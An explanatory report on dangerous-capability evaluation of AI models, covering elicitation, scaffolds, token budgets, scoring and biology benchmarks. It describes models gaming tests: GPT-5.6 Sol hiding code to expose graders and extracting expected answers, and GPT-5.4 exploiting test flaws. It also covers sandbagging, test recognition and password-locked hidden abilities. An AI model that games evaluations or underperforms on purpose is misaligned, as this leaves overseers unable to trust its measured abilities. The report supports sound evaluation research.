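# The shortage of AI evaluators who combine elicitation skill with domain expertise

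## What does an assessor of dangerous AI capabilities do?

A dangerous-capability assessment examines whether an AI model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, usually assess a model before they release it and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs. Governments and independent organisations also carry out assessments. The main part of an assessment is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for one particular test or measurement and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also rest on documents and interviews.

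Assessing dangerous AI capabilities takes both elicitation skill and domain expertise. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best in a test, by using prompts and tools, allowing repeated attempts, adding computing power, removing refusals or training the model further. Domain expertise is working knowledge of a risk field such as virology or offensive cybersecurity (attacking computer systems), including unwritten practical know-how. A dual-skilled evaluator is someone experienced in elicitation and expert in a risk domain.

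People who combine elicitation skill with domain expertise "remain scarce", according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The claim takes up one sentence in a passage on the limits of outside testing, and the Forum offers no count or survey to support it. The Forum's members are also the companies that outsiders would be testing. The claim is that assessments need both skills, that few people have both, and that outside assessment suffers as a result. Any part of this could be wrong. Two specialists working together might do what one person with both skills does, and even a large number of people with both skills would not help much if developers gave them too little time or access.

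### The steps of an assessment

An assessor begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where AI help would matter. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats this step as indispensable because without it evaluators cannot use test results to assess risk. The institute adds that the work often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers usually bring in domain experts, who draw on historical cases and their own analysis of what models may soon be able to do. The details of the threat model affect which tests are needed, since helping someone build a weapon calls for different tests than helping someone steal one.

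The threat model then guides the choice of abilities to test. The usual target is what the Forum calls a "bottleneck", a barrier that now keeps people from causing severe harm. If biologists believe that novices get stuck at the laboratory bench, the test should cover bench work. A mistake in this choice affects every later step. For example, a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that performance varied so much between areas that a low score in one was not enough to judge how much a model could help in the others.

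Assessors next design the tests. They often cannot test the harmful act itself because doing so would be dangerous or illegal, so they build proxies and then have to show that the proxies are good ones. UK AISI's methods vary widely in the resources they need. Automatically marked question sets cover a broad range of material within days. In agent evaluations, the model works through a long task with tools. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, either by testing it on fixed steps of a scenario or by setting it a broad goal and watching how far it gets. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with the AI than with the tools they already had, such as internet search. The institute plans to start with the quick tests and move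 to the slow ones, which can take several weeks, when the quick ones produce worrying results.

Someone with only one of the two skills can easily design a proxy test that measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure ordinary microbiology, and that a capture-the-flag exercise may measure a knack for puzzles. Catching these mistakes takes a person who knows what the real task demands. The designer also has to know how models differ from human candidates. For example, a model may have met the questions in its training data, in which case an expert-looking answer isn't evidence of expertise. The Forum therefore wants people who review test designs to have "deep expertise in both evaluation science and the specific risk domains". Cyber tests pose another design problem because a capable model may act outside the test. After incidents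 in third-party cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and internet access.

Elicitation starts once the assessor has access to the model. UK AISI lists the main methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and building a scaffold. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. OpenAI calls this a harness and notes that a model may finish a task with a harness that preserves progress and retries failed actions, even if it never finishes that task with a simpler one. Some developers also keep versions of a model that rarely or never refuse requests, because the public version may refuse a test task that it is able to do.

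The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with better elicitation. No one can observe it directly. OpenAI advises assessors to report a result as a lower bound if performance is still rising when their budget runs out. Assessors can also overestimate a model's capabilities if they tune their set-up on the same tasks they later use for the test, so UK AISI keeps the tuning tasks separate from the test tasks.

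How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the adversary in the threat model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes matching the effort to the attacker's sophistication. For an unsophisticated attacker, evaluators might try only prompts that get past refusals; for an expert, they could add further training, systematic optimisation of prompts and scaffolds. An elicitation specialist knows how to use these techniques, but it takes someone who knows criminals to judge whether a given group of them would do so.

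Scoring is simple in a capture-the-flag test, where a model either finds the flag or does not, but free-form answers about a laboratory procedure need a marking guide. At UK AISI, domain experts write the guide, a second AI model applies it, and staff calibrate that model's marks against those of human experts.

Assessors must still interpret the raw score. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) argues that evaluators must review each attempt from start to finish, because agents with access to tools may take shortcuts. When METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found some successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

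Failures are harder to interpret than successes. The Frontier Model Forum asks assessors to distinguish between easily fixed faults, such as poor prompting or a broken tool; limits that some adversaries could overcome in some settings; and real barriers. Refusals, unsolvable tasks and deliberate underperformance can also look like inability. If a model gives up halfway through a simulated break-in, an elicitation specialist may notice that the scaffold had dropped an earlier result the model needed, while a professional attacker may see that the model had already done the difficult part and that any competent person could have finished by hand. Either observation would change the conclusion, and each expert might well miss what the other noticed.

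Assessors interpret the score by comparing it with human performance. UK AISI uses experts or non-experts for the comparison, depending on the threat model, and has to decide how long they get, whether they may use the internet and how to keep them motivated. Expert opinion is a cheaper substitute. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version without refusals and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This produces informed estimates of uplift rather than measurements, since no novices take part.

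In the last step, the assessor compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers' policies describe these thresholds in words, for example as significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a biological weapon, so somebody has to decide which test results meet the description. One approach the Forum describes is to compare novices using the model with human experts. If the novices stay well below expert level on the key tasks, the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people well short of expert level pose no unacceptable risk.

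Even a sound score measures only a model's potential for harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, distinguishes this from realised harm, which also depends on where the model is deployed, what the user intends and how its output is filtered. The Frontier Model Forum mentions attempts to combine measured uplift with the number of potential attackers, their likely aims and their real-world chances of success, but acknowledges that there is no agreed method.

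The steps draw on the two skills unevenly:

| Step | Skill | Biology example | Cybersecurity example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Domain expertise | A novice tries to produce a known pathogen | A criminal group tries to disrupt a utility |
| Choice of abilities | Domain expertise | Fixing laboratory work that has gone wrong | Moving from one breached machine to the next |
| Test design | Both | Harmless procedures with similar practical difficulties | A mock network with realistic defences |
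| Elicitation | Mainly elicitation | A version without refusals, with access to scientific papers | A scaffold with security tools and many attempts |
| Scoring and reading of failures | Both | Is a wrong step fatal, or would a better prompt remove it? | Did the model lack skill, or did a tool break? |
| Human comparison | Mainly domain expertise | Virologists answer the same questions | Professional testers attack the same network |
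| Judgement against a threshold | Both | Would this help carry a novice through? | Would success carry over to a defended network? |

### Who does the assessing

AI companies still do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its risk claims.

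Government institutes can draw on experts from elsewhere in the state. Two projects by the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did not require any one person to have all the necessary skills. When the institute tested OpenAI's o1 model, it had help from cyber specialists at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and from biologists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, according to NIST, its parent agency. On a later project, according to OpenAI, CAISI's team combined expertise in cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents.

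Among the non-profits, METR concentrates on autonomous work by AI systems, and SecureBio on biosecurity. Commercial firms range from specialist laboratories to general consultancies. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a general consultancy, for what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* called the field's first embedded partnership. Embedded evaluators have nearly the same access as employees to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Critics who doubted that Accenture was qualified mocked the choice, as Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reported. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said in the same report that the field needs far more standardisation of what makes someone an effective evaluator for a given task.

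OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out their terms. Safety researchers said that the access fell well short of an employee's, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio. Two months earlier, more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had asked companies to embed several organisations across the main risk areas, "each with deep relevant technical expertise". That request applies to each organisation as a whole and doesn't specify how the expertise should be divided among its staff.

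### Testing, review and audit

External assessors may run their own tests, review a developer's reasoning, or audit its conduct. Running their own tests is the most demanding of these. For this work, the Frontier Model Forum lists strong elicitation skills, domain knowledge, command of evaluation methods and experience with threat modelling. Repeating a developer's tests to check the results also takes technical and domain skill, although the developer has already designed the tests.

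A reviewer works from the developer's own evidence. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain, it tested how dangerous a malicious actor could make them. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself, asked outsiders to criticise the method, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments.

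METR has reviewed whole risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), staff read an unredacted version and judged whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), they objected that the company's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Finding a gap like that takes subject knowledge and skill at analyzing arguments, but much less practice at getting a model to complete a task. A reviewer still has to know enough about elicitation to doubt a low score. Reading documents can also miss faults that appear only when someone runs the test.

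An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The standards include the company's own policies and applicable regulations, so an auditor checking compliance may spend more time on governance records, information security and staff interviews than on the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also draws on auditing when it proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Brundage and colleagues expect that some auditing organisations will lack part of the necessary expertise, and suggest using subcontractors and consortia to fill the gap.

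The Forum mentioned the scarcity when discussing tests that outsiders design and run themselves, and its report does not cover regulatory compliance assessments. A shortage of people with both skills could therefore limit independent testing, while people with only one of the skills could still do much of the review and audit work.

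## How far does a test result depend on how skilfully the model is prompted and equipped?

A capability evaluation score describes a model in a particular set-up. The evaluator writes the instructions, chooses the tools, decides when to stop the run and sets the number of tries, and another evaluator could make each of these choices differently. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls this work "part science, part craft" and says that methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models or tasks.

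If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, but if it fails, it might still have succeeded in a better set-up. Weak elicitation therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability. That is enough to show that a model is dangerous, since one convincing success will do. But developers and governments often want to know whether a model can do without stronger safeguards for now, which requires some idea of the most it could do. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) argued that evaluators had no principled way to set such an upper bound, or even to quantify "how hard we tried".

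### What an evaluator can change

Prompts are the easiest part of a test to change, and small mismatches can matter. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 inside Codex, the company's own coding tool, the model often finished by offering the user more help. People mostly use Codex interactively, but METR's tests have no user to reply. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a more direct conflict, in which a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) instructed the model to abstain while the scaffold encouraged it to return as much context as possible. A low score would partly reflect that contradiction.

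Scaffolds range from very simple to elaborate. In ReAct, a common basic design, the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. In METR's Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals and pick the best. Neither design is better for every model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Routine engineering also affects results. METR (2024) found that a public version of ReAct performed very poorly until staff added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that hung.

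Evaluators also usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may read and write during a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the cap helps only if the scaffold can use the extra tokens. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so for long runs evaluators add "compaction", which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

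A model may refuse by ending the test abruptly or by staying in the test but no longer working on the task. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, both kinds of refusal led UK AISI researchers to underestimate models on a cybersecurity test. AISI staff found this by reviewing 6,390 records of test runs, where they also found faults in how models used their tools. An evaluator who spots refusals can ask the developer for a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

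Further training, or fine-tuning, can change the result more than anything the evaluator builds around the model. METR tested successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With a basic scaffold, the raw model solved about 5% of them. After OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions and use tools, it solved about 30%, a gain that METR puts at 26 points. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a trained model for choosing among possible actions. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Outside testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI wrote at the time, in a passage that METR later quoted, that testers would need to do their own fine-tuning to judge the model's risky abilities reliably.

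After the run, somebody has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent tests. The scoring can also be wrong. When METR looked into some surprisingly bad results, it found that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Faults can also raise a score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports discovering, only after the evaluation was finished, that one scaffold's instructions included actual test examples.

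An evaluator can tell a real limit from a fault in the set-up by repairing the fault and running the task again. If the model still gets stuck at the same point with working tools, no refusals and plenty of tokens, a real limit is much more likely. A pass rate alone is not enough because, as AISI points out, it doesn't show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks.

### One attempt or ten

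The number of attempts can decide a result even when two evaluators agree on everything else. Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve a certain task at least 50% of the time, and the model has a 20% chance of solving it on each independent attempt. An evaluator who scores single attempts reports 20%, below the threshold. A second evaluator gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so this evaluator reports about 89%. Four attempts would be enough to cross the threshold, at 59%.

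Both evaluators measured correctly, but the threshold doesn't specify which measurement to use. The right choice depends on the attacker. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable if the attacker can retry easily and in private and can tell when an attempt has worked, such as someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer.

They are a poor model of an attacker for whom failure has consequences. Suppose that each failed attempt on a live network carries a one-in-four chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. On each try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.2, or fails unnoticed and can try again with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The chance of success within ten attempts is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.6^10) / (1 − 0.6), or 49.7%, just under the threshold. In a laboratory, each failure might use up weeks of work and scarce materials.

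An attacker who can't recognise success gains little from repetition either. If they have ten different answers, can't check them and pick one at random, their chance of success is back to 20%. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, measured how much feedback matters. They let models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Repetition raised the models' success rate by 25.2 percentage points when they were told after each submission whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure is generous, because a correct answer counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

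The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model's technique works on only one of five versions of a program, its average success rate across versions is 20%, but every attempt on the other four will fail. An evaluator can check for this by running each task several times and seeing whether the successes are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few.

### How large the measured gaps are

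Early work measured the gains from elicitation by how much more computing power would be needed in training to get the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues made such estimates in 2023, and AISI's protocol cites research that puts the equivalent at five to twenty times as much. Those estimates concern older models. More recent studies keep the model fixed and vary the set-up.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used one simple scaffold throughout, with compaction and up to 999 submissions in each run, and ran each task ten times, half of them with feedback. They then compared success at the budgets evaluators usually publish with success at larger ones:

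| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
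| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gap depends on the kind of task. The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, which left less to gain. HealthBench had a tiny budget but still gained almost nothing, perhaps because a model can run a program to see whether it works but can't test its answer to a medical question. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there varied widely between models.

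Results on cybersecurity tasks depend strongly on how many tokens the model can use. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. Even that limit may have been too low, because all ten models in the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving on capture-the-flag tasks when they reached it.

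The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can manage. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimates that the best current models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours. AISI still uses the smaller budget for some of its tests. It acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but without the cap the success rates are too high to calculate a time. A modest, fixed set-up is a sensible way to compare models, but it is a mistake to read the result as the most an attacker could get out of a model.

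The most direct recent evidence on the effect of scaffolds comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), in which an independent researcher ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that involve web searches and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with a basic ReAct loop and 84% with a scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. This 28-point gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the basic loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off. The gap excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, so the raw scores, which count crashed runs as failures, make them look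 much less useful than they were.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and only the cyber tasks come close to measuring a dangerous ability. The benchmarks do show that gaps of 10 points or more are common enough to change a conclusion, but nobody can add the gap from one benchmark to the score on another.

### When the model breaks the rules

Scoring also calls for judgement, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is likely to complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests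 that would mark its work, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

METR (2026) worked out the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

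The lowest of the three figures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work.

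Counting an attempt as a success when the model stole the answer overstates its ability, because the model has not shown that it can do the work. But it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The right choice depends on the threat model. A stolen answer is no evidence that AI can carry out research unaided, but a security specialist might well be more interested in how the model got at the hidden tests, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system is close to what an intruder does. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators may be able to control part of the problem.

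### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator can usually find a broken tool in the transcript, but a model that deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging, may leave no trace there. To sandbag on its own initiative, a model would first have to recognise that it was being tested. AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 could both distinguish tests from real use when prompted to, although the Opus version showed less awareness of being tested when unprompted. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

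A model does not score lower merely because it recognises a test. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that wording that suggested a test made answers from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, longer and more cautious but had little effect on how many were right. This is weak evidence about frontier models, which may respond differently. A test of dangerous abilities may also have greater consequences for them than an ordinary quiz.

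Researchers can study hidden abilities by training models to have them. In *The Elicitation Game*, they trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out by other means. Because they knew what each model could do, they could check how much of the ability each technique recovered. An evaluator testing a new model doesn't have that knowledge, and the same techniques might not work on an ability that a model hides without being trained to. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed as an open question whether further training on worked examples can reliably overcome sandbagging.

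METR drew some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean transcript therefore counts for less in judging a low score as models get better at recognising tests.

### What a domain expert can miss

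A domain expert with no experience of elicitation can read a model's answers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. For example, a professional penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own networks, might give a model a few prompts and watch it lose track of the task. The tester would be right that the attack would have failed, but the run may have ended because the model ran out of tokens or silently refused to continue. A tester who had never seen these things happen would have little reason to check for them. The tester would then report that the model lacks the skill, and readers would trust the report because an expert wrote it.

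Most of the faults described above lower the score, so they usually lead to false reassurance. The person who made the mistake is unlikely to discover it, because many people expect a low score on a hard test. An expert may also be too impressed by a model, for example when it gives a correct answer that was in the model's training data.

### Do newer models need less elicitation?

This skill may be becoming less important, because developers now train their models to use tools and work through long tasks, which leaves an evaluator less to add. Even in METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's training added 26 points and METR's own efforts only 8. METR later compared its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Neither product did significantly better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled comparisons,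 and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. In AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens did improve performance, by up to 59%, but this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

Other evidence suggests that the scaffold can make a large difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on it. Among Anthropic's three models, this held for the easier tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for the strongest model. But GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points on the harder tasks, so the company that made a model may matter more than how capable it is. METR's comparison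 covered only two models and software tasks, so it doesn't rule out large differences elsewhere.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. AISI found that, across models released over the past year, cyber ability rose about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps last year's budget will therefore underestimate the ability of this year's models by more than they underestimated last year's.

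The counter-view is probably right that clever prompts and custom scaffolds add less than they once did, at least on software tasks. A domain expert with a well-tested standard scaffold and a generous budget can probably elicit much of what a model can do. But interpreting the results has become harder over the same period. Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 without any special scaffold, and choosing between them required people who could read the transcripts and recognise what the model had done.

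## What does expertise in biology add to an assessment?

In a biological assessment, expert judgement often has to stand in for an experiment. Evaluators can often score a model's code automatically by running it, but to test a laboratory procedure, somebody has to carry it out, perhaps over weeks, and with a dangerous pathogen that is out of the question. A skilled elicitor with no biological training could get a model's best answer and still not know whether it would work, or whether it concerns a step where people actually get stuck.

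### Finding the steps that are hard in practice

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests that eight AI companies had reported. Three public question sets came up most often. All three consist of difficult biology questions and produce a percentage, so an outsider might miss the large differences that Ho and Berg found between them. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy resembled a science quiz, possibly because its makers wanted a tool for removing hazardous knowledge from models. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, models must find errors that the test's makers planted in published procedures. Real errors may look different, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

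Ho and Berg judged SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative because it targets tacit knowledge, unwritten know-how such as what to suspect first when an experiment fails. A biologist can recognise which questions depend on it, whereas an elicitor may see only that some questions are harder than others.

A biologist can also judge whether a technically correct answer would be useful. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test in which an AI agent tries to design DNA sequences that get past suppliers' safety checks. The launch version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task. A version without refusals set a new record, evading one commercial checking system on the large majority of attempts. An elicitation specialist could have found this difference, but SecureBio added a judgement about laboratory work, that the method was already known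 and would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the VCT, with support from the Frontier Model Forum, to measure how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, aiming for problems that matter in practice and whose answers are not on the internet. They left out explicitly hazardous material. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) explains that the model receives a laboratory scenario with the necessary information and has to identify which factors are relevant. Many questions include images.

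A second version, released in July 2026, has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who marked each statement true or false at random would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about 1 time in 1,000.

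In the test's reported results, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Experts can score this low even if they judge most statements correctly, because they get credit for a question only when they judge every statement in it correctly. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The expert then gets the whole question right 0.78^6, or about 23%, of the time. Someone who is right about each statement 90% of the time gets 53%, so a modest advantage on single statements can more than double the score.

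Recent models score at about that higher level. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on four SecureBio tests. SecureBio has published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on three of them:

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% (21.1% on the text-only questions of version 2) | about 54% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, text-only questions of version 2) |
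| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 60% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of concern | 31% | not given | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 68% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The two VCT results are not directly comparable because Reflection AI used only the text questions. The expert figures are also rough, since in several of these tests each expert answered only questions matched to their field. The models still lead by a wide margin, and SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every individual expert on each of its knowledge tests.

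Refusals can distort even a multiple-choice test. In an assessment of another unreleased model, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests but scored higher than the other models on the questions they answered. An elicitor would notice the refusals, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the answered questions were easier. If they were, a score based only on those questions overstates the model's ability.

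### What a high score leaves open

VCT scores also show little about what happens after someone receives a good answer. Ho and Berg describe two objections from people who doubt that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons. The first is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by doing and no written test measures. The second is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The companies' tests covered neither point well, and even their trials with human participants were often text-based.

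Ho and Berg think both objections have some force, but that sceptics may overstate them. Virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests are weak evidence that AI could enable an amateur. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the danger was plausible and nobody could rule it out.

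They also argue that a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. But a low score is reassuring only if the elicitation was good. An elicitor alone can't judge whether the questions test what stops people in real life, and a high score is alarming only if they do.

### When a laboratory trial points the other way

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of the kind Ho and Berg had thought necessary. In a laboratory, 153 novices worked either with help from mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the internet group.

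In the trial, AI multiplied novices' chance of success on individual tasks by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing that chance or more than doubling it.

The 1.4-fold estimate and the main outcome seem hard to reconcile. Suppose a workflow has three independent steps and novices manage each one 40% of the time. About 6% would complete all three. If AI raised the chance of success on each step by 1.4 times, to 56%, about 18% would finish, which is 13 or 14 people in a group the size of Hong's. The true effect may be smaller, or the steps may not be independent because one especially difficult step stops almost everyone, with or without AI. Someone who knows the laboratory work could say which step that is likely to be, and whether better advice would get a novice past it.

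The trial is compatible with the VCT scores because they measure different things. A VCT question supplies the relevant details, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, describe them to the model and carry out its advice by hand. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project to make biological evaluations comparable across organisations, draws the same distinction between testing a model and testing how access to AI changes human performance. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) likewise puts more weight on what a person can do at the bench than on what AI can do in a computational benchmark.

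Trials have their own biases. Ho and Berg point out that a trial may overstate the danger if its tasks are too simple or if it provides equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may understate the danger if participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker. The models in Hong's trial are also more than a year old, and novices may not have elicited their best performance.

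Reflection AI's report contains a similar conflict for a single model, Beam, which scored 52% on the VCT's text questions, well over twice the expert figure. The company also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus that scientists had already recreated. Ten used Beam, ten used Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria that specialists had written and weighted. Nine of the people with Beam and eight of those with Kimi K3 scored zero.

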